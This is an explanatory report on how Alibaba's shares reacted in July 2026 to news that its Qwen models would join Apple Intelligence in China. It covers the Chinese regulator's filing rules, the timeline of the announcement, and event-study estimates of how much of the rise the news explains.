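# The market reaction to Alibaba's Qwen joining Apple Intelligence in China, July 2026

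## What did Alibaba and China's regulator announce in July 2026?

On 15 July 2026 the Chinese technology group Alibaba confirmed that Qwen, its family of AI models, would become part of Apple Intelligence for users in China. Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for its phones, tablets, computers and headset. About half an hour earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had published a list of newly registered AI services that included Apple's. Alibaba's US-traded shares rose nearly 6 percent before the New York market opened.

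Alibaba started in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online marketplace, and most people still know it for shopping. Its cloud computing arm, Alibaba Cloud, develops Qwen, called Qianwen or Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese, which is also the name of a consumer app. Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own machines. In China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Alibaba Cloud vice-president Ye Jieping described the family as open-source at every size and for every type of content. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 open models, and that users had downloaded them for free over 3 billion times in six months, more than the models of Meta or Google's parent Alphabet.

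Apple announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, launched it in the United States that October and brought it to the European Union in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. It summarises emails, drafts text, edits pictures and extends Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Outside China, the first version ran on models Apple had trained itself, with an option to send some questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and Apple's own models were not registered there.

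By March 2024 the CAC had approved 117 generative AI products, none of them foreign-developed, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in GZERO Media's *Why Apple’s having a rotten time in China*. That November a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that approval would be "simple and straightforward" for a foreign device maker using a Chinese company's already-approved model, while foreign companies without a local partner faced a "difficult and long process", according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The official did not describe a ban on foreign models, but a company that wanted to sell AI phones in China soon had a strong reason to find a Chinese supplier.

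### The filing system

The CAC and six other state bodies issued the relevant rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in China with text, images, audio, video or similar content. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. The Measures therefore don't apply when an engineering team tests a model in-house, but they would apply if Apple offered the same model to its customers in China.

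Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The wording is broad enough to cover most consumer chatbots. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a note from the law firm Han Kun, called these two duties the core regulatory requirement for such products. The note also said that two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and told a developer that the app lacked the permits it needed to operate in China.

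Registration has two tiers. Providers register generative AI services with the CAC, while companies whose apps only call an already registered model, for example through a programming interface, have them recorded by the local cyberspace office. At the end of June 2025, the national tier had 439 services and the local tier had 233 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Apple's July 2026 entry was in the national tier, meaning that Apple registered its own service rather than just recording an app that calls Qwen. This is consistent with The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, which reported the following month that Qwen was not the only model involved.

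The Chinese word for this step is *bei'an* (备案), meaning "putting on record". English-language newspapers mostly wrote "approval" or "licence", which overstates the formality but is roughly right about the effect, since a provider must first go through a security assessment and risks penalties if it launches early. Apple faced that risk in March 2026, when a software fault briefly let some users in China download and activate Apple Intelligence. Ma (2026) reported in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* that Apple had fixed the fault and said it was still going through the regulatory process. The Next Web carried a warning at the time that even a short accidental release might count as offering an unregistered service.

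A filing removes that obstacle, but it sets no launch date and does not oblige the provider to launch. On the day of the notice, Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026) listed work that Apple still had to finish, including adapting the software for Chinese users and finding a way around its reliance on Google's image search. Months later, Apple still stated on its support page for iOS 27 features that Apple Intelligence would not currently work for residents of China.

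### The notice of 15 July

The regulator's announcement consists of one sentence and an image of the list. The sentence, in the copy that the news portal Sina reposted from the CAC's public account (网信中国, 2026), cites the Interim Measures and announces the filing details of seven newly added services that provide generative AI on phones. Of these, it names only "Apple Intelligence". *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (张, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, reproduced the same sentence and added nothing. Neither Alibaba nor Baidu, the search company that later turned out to be Apple's other partner, appears in that text.

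Reporters copied the contents of the image into their stories. The fullest version is in 香港商報's *阿里美股盤前升6% 千問傳集成至Apple智能*, from the Hong Kong Commercial Daily, which matched each service to the phones it covers:

- Apple Intelligence, for Apple phones
- Huawei's Xiaoyi model, for Huawei phones
- AndesGPT, for Oppo phones
- Vivo's Lanxin on-device model, for Vivo phones
- Xiaomi's Pengpai AI, for Xiaomi phones
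- Galaxy AI, for Samsung phones
- the Nubia Doubao phone model, for phones from ZTE, Nubia's parent company

Unlike Apple's entry, the Nubia entry has an outside supplier's brand in its name. Doubao is the AI model of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) had completed Apple's registration a week earlier, on 8 July, according to 财闻's *阿里千问将作为AI能力集成至苹果智能！阿里巴巴美股盘前上涨近6%* (2026). Apple set up that company in January 2025, with US$35 million of registered capital, to work on software development, data processing and storage, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Apple World Today (2025). Nothing suggests that the public knew of the filing before 15 July.

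The CAC had never before cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple's registration was part of a batch that included its main Chinese rivals. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) described the notice as removing a key regulatory hurdle for Apple and Samsung, the two foreign companies on the list.

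### What Alibaba said

Alibaba answered reporters' questions with a two-sentence statement, which several Chinese outlets printed in almost identical words. According to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *阿里巴巴：阿里千问将作为AI能力集成至Apple智能* (2026), Alibaba said Qwen would join Apple Intelligence "as an AI capability" and bring intelligent experiences to Chinese users of iOS, iPadOS, macOS and visionOS, the operating systems of the iPhone, the iPad, Apple's computers and its Vision Pro headset. It also said users would be able to use Qwen's abilities, such as "text and image understanding" and "content generation", directly on Apple devices without switching between apps.

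In a shorter English version, Alibaba told Reuters that Qwen would be "integrated into Apple Intelligence experiences" on the same four systems for users in China, as quoted in The Standard's *Apple Intelligence AI service registered with China's cyberspace regulator*. The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, paraphrased a representative as promising text and image generation. The Chinese text mentions understanding text and images, and generating "content" of an unspecified kind.

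Apple's filing on the regulator's list was for phones, while Alibaba's statement also named tablets, computers and a headset. When Alibaba announced the product itself on 31 October, the Qwen features came only to iOS at first, 徐 (2026) reported in *清晨官宣：阿里巴巴与 Apple 达成合作，将千问集成至 Apple 智能*.

Some of the coverage went further than either text. Tolomia (2026) was headlined *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, and The Next Web's headline was *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence*. The CAC had registered Apple's service without mentioning Qwen, and Alibaba had called Qwen one capability inside that service. An investor who read only the headlines could easily have thought that Qwen would answer every request on every iPhone in China.

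A good deal was missing that day:

- *The launch date.* Neither the CAC nor Alibaba gave one.
- *The money.* Alibaba did not disclose whether Apple would pay for Qwen, whether Alibaba would pay for the placement, or whether the two would share revenue from users.
- *The features.* Alibaba listed abilities but did not tie them to particular Apple functions such as Siri or the writing tools.
- *The place where Qwen would run.* The CAC's category was on-device AI, but Alibaba did not specify whether Qwen would work on the phone's own chip or in a data centre, where each answer costs somebody computing time.
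- *The version of Siri.* Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026) found it unclear from the day's coverage whether the registration extended to Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple had announced in June.

Apple, which could have clarified most of these points, did not immediately respond to Reuters. In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building software to check and modify the output of Apple's own models so that it met Chinese censorship rules, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025). Alibaba's July statement neither confirmed nor denied that account.

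### Baidu's part

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes its own AI models. Reuters reported on 15 July, citing one unnamed source, that Apple's service would draw on models from both Baidu and Alibaba. Baidu's involvement is well established, because a company representative told the South China Morning Post that Baidu was working with Apple on AI features for Apple Intelligence in China. Daring Fireball reproduced the newspaper's passage.

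Baidu's role is less clear. TechNode's *Baidu to power AI search for Apple's Apple Intelligence in China* (2026), published a day later and citing unnamed sources, describes an AI search feature that would understand images and text and improve Siri for the Chinese market, with Qwen supplying the underlying AI. Alibaba had also promised that Qwen would understand images and text, so on 16 July nobody outside the companies could tell where one supplier's work stopped and the other's began. Anyone valuing the deal had to consider that Alibaba might be sharing the most heavily used features with a competitor.

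### The order of events

Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in July, so the afternoon's news in China came out before dawn in New York. The CAC's notice reached financial news services within about a minute, going by the flash from the business broadcaster Yicai (第一财经), *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). The earliest timestamped report of Qwen's role is 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问将作为AI能力集成至苹果智能* (2026), which credited STAR Market Daily. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) followed in English, and Yicai published the reply it received from Alibaba in 陈's *阿里回应：千问将作为AI能力集成至Apple智能* (2026).

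| Beijing | New York | Event on 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16:03 | 04:03 | Sina reposts the CAC's notice (网信中国) |
| 16:04 | 04:04 | Yicai sends a news flash on the notice (第一财经) |
| 16:27 | 04:27 | A Hangzhou news site carries CCTV's report (张) |
| 16:38 | 04:38 | First timed report that Qwen will join Apple Intelligence (凤凰网科技) |
| 16:45 | 04:45 | First of the English reports (TechNode) |
| 16:46 | 04:46 | Securities Times prints Alibaba's statement (证券时报) |
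| 17:02 | 05:02 | Yicai prints Alibaba's statement (陈) |
| 17:25 | 05:25 | First timed report of the rise in Alibaba's US shares (财闻) |
| 21:30 | 09:30 | Regular trading opens in New York |

These are publication times, and the events themselves happened slightly earlier. STAR Market Daily must have had Alibaba's confirmation before 16:38, so the confirmation came about 35 minutes after the notice.

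The timing mattered because Alibaba's shares trade in both Hong Kong and New York. The notice appeared three minutes after normal trading in Hong Kong, where the ordinary shares are listed, stopped at 16:00 and only a short closing auction remained. In New York, investors buy American depositary shares (ADSs) under the ticker BABA. An ADS is a US-traded security that represents a fixed number of a foreign company's ordinary shares, which a bank holds for investors. One Alibaba ADS represents eight ordinary shares, so an ADS price of $120 corresponds to $15 per ordinary share, or about HK$117.

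Because Hong Kong's market was closing, the first investors with much time to trade on the news were those trading US shares in New York's premarket session, which conventionally runs from 4:00 a.m. until the regular session opens at 9:30 a.m. Volumes are usually small that early, so a modest number of orders can move a price further than they would at midday. 财闻 reported a rise of nearly 6 percent four hours before the regular session opened.

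## How far did the shares move, and how much of that was the Apple news?

Alibaba's ADSs closed at $117.70 in New York on 15 July, up 4.79 percent, which added about $12.9 billion to the company's market value. An index of Chinese companies listed in the US rose nearly 3 percent the same day, and some of the biggest gains were at companies with no connection to Apple. If Alibaba would have risen in line with that index anyway, the Apple news explains a little over a third of the gain, or around $5 billion. Alibaba lost that lead over the index the next day. The jump before the market opened is much better evidence of an Apple effect than the gain at the close.

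### The price record

The starting price is the 14 July close, from Simply Wall St's *Alibaba (BABA) Joins Apple To Bring Qwen AI To Devices In China* (2026). 香港商報 and Webull's *Why Is Alibaba Stock Surging Wednesday?* each quoted a premarket price. 第一财经's *纳斯达克中国金龙指数涨超3%* (2026) covered the market half an hour after it opened, and 财闻 reported the close and the next morning's trading in Hong Kong. The daily changes for 14 and 16 July come from two 第一财经 reports, *热门中概股涨跌不一，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收跌0.11%* and *热门中概股多数上涨，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨1.79%* (both 2026).

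| New York time | Market | Alibaba's price per ADS | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July, 16:00 | New York, close | $112.32 | −0.03% |
| 15 July, 07:56 | New York, premarket | $118.94 | +5.9% |
| 15 July, time not given | New York, premarket | $116.43 | +3.66% |
| 15 July, 10:04 | New York, regular session | above $120 | more than +7% |
| 15 July, 16:00 | New York, close | $117.70 | +4.79% |
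| 15 July, 22:49 | Hong Kong, morning of 16 July | trades as ordinary shares | more than +4% |
| 16 July, 16:00 | New York, close | about $117.50 | −0.17% |

Except for the closes, the times are when the reports appeared. The $120 and $117.50 figures are calculated from the percentages. The other prices are consistent with one another. $117.70 is 4.79 percent above $112.32, and both premarket prices imply the same starting price.

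Reports that morning put Alibaba's rise at anywhere from 3.7 percent to more than 6 percent, mostly because reporters checked the price at different times. At $116.43, the shares were up 3.66 percent, which Webull described as nearly 4 percent. The Next Web wrote 3.7 percent in its article and 4 percent in its headline, so these three figures could describe the same price. A 5 percent rise corresponds to $117.94, and a 6 percent rise to $119.06. Both are within the day's price range in the table, so all of these reports could have been accurate when written, but none of them gives the result for the full day.

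Thin premarket trading widened the spread. MarketWatch's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd. ADR Outperforms Market on Strong Trading Day* (2026) put the 50-day average volume at 12.1 million ADSs in early July, about half a percent of all ADSs. Most of that trading happens in the regular session.

Hong Kong's market had closed before the first reports of Qwen's role, so shares there reacted the next morning. By 10:49 on 16 July, Alibaba and Baidu were each up more than 4 percent, 财闻 reported. Most of Alibaba's rise in Hong Kong repeated its overnight rise in New York. The two securities are claims on the same company, and traders who can buy in one market and sell in the other keep the prices close, so adding the two rises would count the same news twice.

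### What the gains were worth

Alibaba's market value rose by about $12.9 billion. A value of $282.1 billion at $117.70 per ADS implies about 2.4 billion ADSs, and each gained $5.38. The number of ADSs is a little uncertain. Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* listed 2.49 billion in September, which would raise the gain to $13.4 billion and the market value to about $293 billion. At the morning's high, when the shares were up more than 7 percent, the gain was at least $18.8 billion on the lower count, so roughly $6 billion of it was lost by the close.

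The $12.9 billion is a gain in market value, which is the latest price multiplied by all shares, including the great majority that did not trade. Alibaba received none of it, and investors spent far less than that on the shares that day. Average daily volume is worth about $1.4 billion at the 14 July price.

Apple's gain was far larger in dollars. 每日经济新闻's *苹果股价升破6月初高点刷新纪录新高 总市值报4.71万亿美元* (2026) reported a market value of $4.71 trillion when the shares stood at $320.53 on 13 July, which implies 14.7 billion shares. MacDailyNews' *Apple shares hit new all-time closing and intraday highs* (2026) reported that they closed that day at $317.31. A 4 percent rise from that close is worth $187 billion. StockStory's *Why Apple (AAPL) Stock Is Up Today* (2026) put the rise at 4.2 percent on the afternoon of 15 July, which would be worth $196 billion. These figures leave out Apple's move on 14 July,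 but even a 2 percent change that day would alter them by less than $4 billion.

Apple gained roughly $190 billion in market value, more than fourteen times as much as Alibaba, although its shares rose by a slightly smaller percentage. The ratio mostly reflects Apple's size and is weak evidence of which company got the better deal.

### Separating company news from the market

Financial economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share's move came from a particular piece of news. They predict what the share would have done without the news and subtract that from what it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

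abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta measures how much the share tends to move with the market. With a beta of 0.8, a 1 percent rise in the market goes with a 0.8 percent rise in the share. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of daily returns that end before the event, so that the event does not affect the prediction.

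Published betas for Alibaba vary. Google Finance gave 0.79 in September, while Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (BABA)* gave 0.40 in the autumn. Data providers use different periods and intervals between prices, and both figures date from after the event, so they are only rough substitutes for a proper estimate.

Alpha matters less over a single day, and the calculations below set it to zero. Alibaba's shares had lost about 23 percent between the start of the year and 14 July, or roughly 0.2 percent per trading day. If we assumed that decline would continue, each result would be about 0.2 percentage points higher.

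The S&P 500, the usual benchmark for large US companies, rose 0.38 percent on 15 July, according to 金融界's *美股存储芯片“雪崩”！SK海力士大跌9%，闪迪、美光跌超8%* (2026). With a beta of 0.79:

1. The market predicts a rise of 0.79 × 0.38 = 0.30 percent for Alibaba.
2. Alibaba rose 4.79 percent.
3. The abnormal return is 4.79 − 0.30 = 4.49 percent, worth about $12.1 billion.

The lower beta changes the estimate to 4.64 percent. The choice of beta makes little difference because the market barely moved, and against this benchmark almost the whole rise looks like company news.

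The choice of market index matters much more. 金融界 reported that the Nasdaq Golden Dragon China Index, which tracks Chinese companies whose shares trade in the US, rose nearly 3 percent that day. If we take the rise as 3 percent and use a beta of 1, which treats Alibaba as a typical member of the index, the abnormal return falls to 1.79 percent, or $4.8 billion.

| Benchmark | Its rise on 15 July | Beta used | Alibaba's abnormal return | In dollars |
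|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.38% | 0.40 | 4.64% | $12.5 billion |
| S&P 500 | 0.38% | 0.79 | 4.49% | $12.1 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | 0.62% | 1 | 4.17% | $11.2 billion |
| Seven largest US technology companies | 2.47% | 1 | 2.32% | $6.2 billion |
| Golden Dragon index | about 3% | 0.8 | 2.4% | $6.4 billion |
| Golden Dragon index | about 3% | 1 | 1.8% | $4.8 billion |
| Golden Dragon index | about 3% | 1.2 | 1.2% | $3.2 billion |

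The betas of 0.8, 1 and 1.2 are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on beta. The seven-company index, compiled by the Chinese data provider Wind, covers Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla.

The Chinese index is the better benchmark. Like the companies in it, Alibaba is exposed to China's economy, Chinese regulation and foreign investors' appetite for Chinese shares, which the S&P 500 barely reflects. Prices that day support the choice. At 10:04, Alibaba and KE Holdings, which runs a Chinese housing platform, were both up more than 7 percent, 第一财经 reported. The video site Bilibili was up more than 5 percent. Neither KE Holdings nor Bilibili had a part in Apple Intelligence, so at least some of the rise in Chinese shares that morning had another cause.

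Subtracting the Chinese index's rise may understate the Apple effect. Alibaba is a member of the index, so part of the 3 percent is Alibaba's own rise. If Alibaba made up a tenth of the index, the other members rose about 2.8 percent, and the abnormal return becomes 2.0 percent instead of 1.8. Baidu, another member, also had Apple news. Some investors may also have read the registration of a US company's AI service as a sign of better relations between Beijing and foreign business, and bought Chinese shares in general. Subtracting the index would then remove some of the effect that the calculation is supposed to measure. These factors don't seem large enough to bring the estimate back up to 4.5 percent, particularly since a housing company was among the day's big gainers.

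### How long the lead lasted

Alibaba's lead over the Golden Dragon index of Chinese shares shrank from about 4 percentage points half an hour into the session to 1.8 points at the close. On 16 July the index rose another 1.79 percent while Alibaba fell 0.17 percent, according to 第一财经.

Researchers often add up abnormal returns over several days, because investors may need time to understand an announcement or may overreact to it. With a beta of 1, Alibaba's total for 15 and 16 July is 1.8 − 2.0, or about −0.2 percent, which means the shares did about as well as the index over the two days. The total is 0.8 percent with a beta of 0.8, and −1.1 percent with a beta of 1.2.

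If the deal added $12 billion of lasting value, it is unclear why Alibaba was level with its peers two days later. The Apple news may still have been worth something to Alibaba. Other Chinese companies may have had good news of their own on 16 July, or Alibaba may have had bad news that offset the good. Some holders may also have sold to take a quick profit, since the shares had risen 20 percent in six trading days.

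A single day is also a very small sample. Researchers judge whether an abnormal return is unusual by comparing it with the share's usual daily variation. Suppose that Alibaba's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a reasonable guess for a share this volatile. If the returns follow a normal distribution, a move of at least 1.8 points in either direction would happen on more than a third of days without any news, and a move of at least 4.5 points would happen on about one day in forty. Whether the move on 15 July was unusual therefore depends on the benchmark.

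Event studies are most convincing when they average many similar announcements, because the effects of unrelated events then tend to cancel out. With one company and one date, there is nothing to average. The method also can't divide a day's return between two pieces of news that reached investors at the same time, which was a problem on 15 July.

### What else was moving prices

Inflation was the main economic news. 香港商報 reported in a headline on its website that evening that US consumer and producer prices for June had both come in lower than expected, and that expectations of a July interest rate rise had dropped sharply. Lower expected interest rates usually help shares because they make future profits worth more to investors today. US rates affect Hong Kong fairly directly, since its currency is tied to the US dollar and its interest rates tend to follow American ones.

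Any US inflation figures published that morning came too late to explain Alibaba's first jump, since the government normally releases them at 8:30 a.m. New York time. 财闻 reported a rise of nearly 6 percent at 5:25, less than an hour after the first timed report about Qwen, and 香港商報 had the shares up 5.9 percent at 7:56. The wider US market was quiet, with Nasdaq futures up 0.31 percent and S&P 500 futures up 0.09 percent in Webull's premarket report. It's hard to find an explanation other than the Qwen news for a sudden rise of that size before dawn in New York, although premarket prices for other Chinese shares would make the case firmer.

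The rest of the day's trading fits the Apple explanation less well. If the news was worth 5.9 percent and the general rise in Chinese shares had added to that, Alibaba should have finished around 8 or 9 percent up. Instead it finished below its premarket price, so early buyers had probably paid too much.

Investors were also moving money between sectors. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each rose more than 3 percent on 15 July, while the memory chip makers Micron, SanDisk and Western Digital fell more than 8 percent and SK Hynix fell 9 percent. 金融界 attributed the chip losses to profit-taking after a long rise, and the gains elsewhere to cooling inflation and a good start to earnings season. These moves nearly cancelled out in the S&P 500, so the index changed little. Alibaba's online shopping and cloud businesses have more in common with Amazon's than with Micron's, and its 4.79 percent rise looks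 much less remarkable when compared with Amazon's.

The Hang Seng Tech index, which covers technology companies listed in Hong Kong, was up 3 percent on the morning of 16 July. The rise in New York came earlier, so the index's gain can't explain it, but it is relevant to Alibaba's gain in Hong Kong. Alibaba rose a little over 1 percentage point more than the index, which is close to the lower estimates from New York. The short-video company Kuaishou was up more than 6 percent and Xiaomi 5 percent, according to 财闻. Kuaishou's larger gain points to a general rally in Chinese technology and AI shares because, unlike Xiaomi, it did not have its own AI service on the regulator's list.

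PrismML, a start-up founded by researchers from the California Institute of Technology, also released compressed versions of a Qwen model on 14 July. The Next Web reported that the company had cut the model from about 54 gigabytes to under 4, small enough for an iPhone 15. Alibaba's shares slipped 0.03 percent that day. Investors apparently did not think the release changed much for Alibaba, unless the news reached them only after the market closed.

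The news may have mattered more to Apple's shares than to Alibaba's. *Why Apple Stock Climbed to a New All-Time High Today* (Tenebruso, 2026) gave two reasons for Apple's record: a CNBC report that Apple was testing PrismML's technology, and the regulator's decision in China. The first matters because Apple would need to pay for less data-centre computing if large models could run on the phone itself. *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026), from the German financial news agency dpa-AFX, credited good news about both AI and iPhone sales. Such articles are weak evidence of what caused a price move, because their writers match the day's most prominent news about a company to its share price, and on most days nobody can check whether they chose correctly.

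Apple's shares had already set a record close on 13 July, two days before the notice, on fewer trades than usual. MacRumors' *Apple Stock Hits Record Territory as Traders Sour on AI Spending* (2026) linked the run to investors' doubts about other technology companies' spending on AI, and to hopes for a foldable iPhone in September. On 15 July, Apple rose about 1.6 percentage points more than Wind's seven-company index, which includes Apple. On that measure, $70 billion to $80 billion of its gain was specific to the company, and that amount reflects PrismML and the iPhone sales figures as well as the registration in China.

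### The larger jump a week earlier

Alibaba's shares had moved much further on 8 July. They jumped about 12 percent in Hong Kong after the company's earnings outlook leaked, and the New York-listed ADSs closed more than 11 percent up, according to 东方财富网's *纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨2.05% 阿里巴巴涨超11%* (2026). Morningstar's *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026) noted that the ADSs were on course during that session for their biggest daily percentage rise since August 2025.

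The Golden Dragon index rose 2.05 percent that day. With a beta of 1, Alibaba's abnormal return was about 9 percent, or $21 billion, roughly five times the figure for 15 July on the same benchmark. If the guess of 2 percentage points for the standard deviation is about right, the return was more than four standard deviations, well outside ordinary variation. The shares clearly reacted to company news that day, and much more strongly than they did to the Apple news.

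Apple's registration in China is also dated 8 July, a week before the regulator published it. If traders had learned of it that day, part of the earlier jump would have been a reaction to the Apple news, and the calculation for 15 July would miss it. There is no sign that they did. The leaked outlook is enough to explain the earlier jump, and it would be odd for the shares to rise more on an early rumour of the registration than on the confirmed news.

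Alibaba's ADSs rose from $98.14 at the close on 7 July to $117.70 at the close on 15 July. More than half of that increase came on 8 July, before the Apple news, and a little over a quarter came on the day of the news. At the 15 July close, the shares were still about 20 percent below where they had started the year.

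## Why did the shares rise on a partnership known since February 2025?

Investors had known about Alibaba's partnership with Apple for seventeen months when the shares jumped in July 2026. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, a standard theory in finance, share prices already reflect all public information, so old news should not move them. Traders call such news "priced in". The most likely reason for the jump is that the deal was only partly priced in, because it was doubtful whether Beijing and Washington would let the product reach customers.

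### What investors knew before July 2026

The technology news site The Information reported on 11 February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba to help develop AI features for iPhones in China, according to Pandaily's *Joseph Tsai Confirms Alibaba's Cooperation with Apple*. Alibaba's shares rose 8.5 percent in Hong Kong and about 5 percent in US premarket trading. On 13 February, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership at the World Governments Summit in Dubai and said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies before choosing Alibaba. The shares rose as much as 9.2 percent that day, to their highest level since 2022, according to Fortune's *Alibaba shares surge to highest since 2022 on AI rally* (2025).

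The same partnership had already moved the shares twice in one week. The second move makes sense because a chairman's public statement is more reliable than a report from unnamed sources. Song's *Apple confirms AI partnership with Alibaba for China market* gave the share price after the confirmation as HK$121 and the company's market value as HK$2.3 trillion. A 9 percent rise to that level is worth about $24 billion, nearly twice the $12.9 billion that Alibaba gained on 15 July 2026.

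The Apple news accounted for only part of Alibaba's rally in early 2025. Between 13 January and the close on 12 February, Alibaba's Hong Kong shares gained 46 percent, against 25 percent for the Hang Seng Tech index. Without the 8.5 percent rise that followed The Information's report, the gain would still have been about 35 percent. Fortune attributed the rally to growing optimism about Alibaba's own AI after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released models that alarmed Wall Street. That optimism may well have made the shares rise more on the Apple news than they otherwise would have.

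The first public setback came on 17 May 2025, when the New York Times reported that White House and congressional officials were scrutinising the plan. They worried that it would improve a Chinese company's AI and give censored chatbots a wider audience, according to DealStreetAsia's *Trump administration concerned by Apple's plan to put Alibaba's AI on iPhones*. They also thought it would leave Apple more exposed to Chinese laws on censorship and data sharing. Defense Department and intelligence officials were examining Alibaba's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the military, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025).

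On the next trading day, 19 May, Alibaba fell as much as 4.8 percent in Hong Kong. *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025) reported that the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index fell as much as 1.4 percent. Alibaba had recently missed revenue forecasts and its shares had been sliding for several sessions, so the scrutiny may not fully explain why it fell further than the index. Nobody had cancelled or changed the deal. If investors sold because it had become less likely to go ahead, some of its value must have been in the price already. Catherine Lim, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote at the time that US resistance put Alibaba's potential cloud revenue at risk.

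The next obstacle was regulatory approval in Beijing. The Financial Times reported on 4 June 2025 that applications from Apple and Alibaba had stalled at the CAC, according to The Standard's *Apple and Alibaba's AI rollout in China delayed by Trump's trade war*. The companies had submitted several jointly developed AI products that year, according to a passage from the Financial Times quoted by 9to5Mac. The newspaper's two sources blamed the delay on growing geopolitical uncertainty between China and the United States. In July 2026, The Next Web instead blamed Beijing's content-filtering requirements and security evaluation.

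Investors would have judged the odds of approval differently depending on which account they believed. Apple and Alibaba could meet a filtering requirement with more engineering, so approval would be mostly a matter of time. But they could do very little about a trade dispute, and investors who blamed the dispute had reason to fear that approval might never come.

Apple Intelligence then appeared on some iPhones in China in the early hours of 31 March 2026, without approval. Apple withdrew it about three hours later, according to CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch* (2026). Users posted screenshots of real-time translation, photo clean-up and Genmoji, Apple's tool for making custom emoji. Apple evidently had a version that ran on iPhones in China, which was mildly encouraging for investors who had doubted it could build one.

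Mark Gurman of Bloomberg said that Apple was not planning an imminent launch, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live in China Before Regulatory Approval* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China* (2026) found it unclear whose models the software was using, and cited a leaker who believed they were Baidu's. One leaker's belief is thin evidence, but more than a year after Tsai's confirmation, an outsider could reasonably wonder whether Apple would win approval and launch with another company's AI instead of Alibaba's.

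### How removing doubt moves a price

Suppose that the deal would add a certain amount to Alibaba's market value if investors were sure it would go ahead. While they are unsure, they pay only a fraction of that amount, roughly in proportion to the probability. When good news raises the probability, the market value rises:

rise in market value = value of the deal × (probability after the news − probability before it)

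If the deal is worth $20 billion and investors think it 60 percent likely, the share price already includes $12 billion of it. News that makes the deal certain adds the other $8 billion, so the shares can rise even though investors already knew about the partnership.

We can also run the calculation backwards, from the rise in the shares to the value of the deal. Assume that the Apple news caused the whole $12.9 billion gain and that it made the deal certain:

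1. If investors had thought approval 70 percent likely, the news removed the remaining 30 percent of doubt. The implied value is 12.9 ÷ 0.30, or about $43 billion, of which $30 billion was already in the price.
2. If they had thought it 30 percent likely, the news removed 70 percent. The implied value is 12.9 ÷ 0.70, or about $18 billion, of which between $5 billion and $6 billion was already in the price.

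Because the size of the rise is fixed, a higher starting probability implies a more valuable deal. If only a little doubt was left and removing it still added $12.9 billion, the whole deal must be worth much more than that.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, and for the $4.8 billion that remains after subtracting the rise in US-listed Chinese shares.

| Probability of approval before the news | Deal value if the Apple news added $12.9 billion | Deal value if it added $4.8 billion |
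|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18 billion | $7 billion |
| 50% | $26 billion | $10 billion |
| 70% | $43 billion | $16 billion |
| 90% | $129 billion | $48 billion |

These figures are estimates that range from $7 billion to $129 billion, depending on the probability assumed. Investors' actual probabilities are unknown. It is also unclear how much of the rise in the shares came from the partnership, because other news was moving Chinese shares on the same day.

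At the top of the range, the deal would be worth $129 billion, nearly half of Alibaba's market value. That is hard to believe for one feature on one company's devices in one country. Either investors had been much less than 90 percent sure of approval, or the Apple news caused much less than the full gain.

Assuming that a launch was certain after the news is also too generous. *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration* (Li, 2026) described the registration as a regulatory milestone that brought a launch closer, but Apple had given no date. If the probability rose only from 70 to 90 percent, the implied value would be about $65 billion instead of $43 billion.

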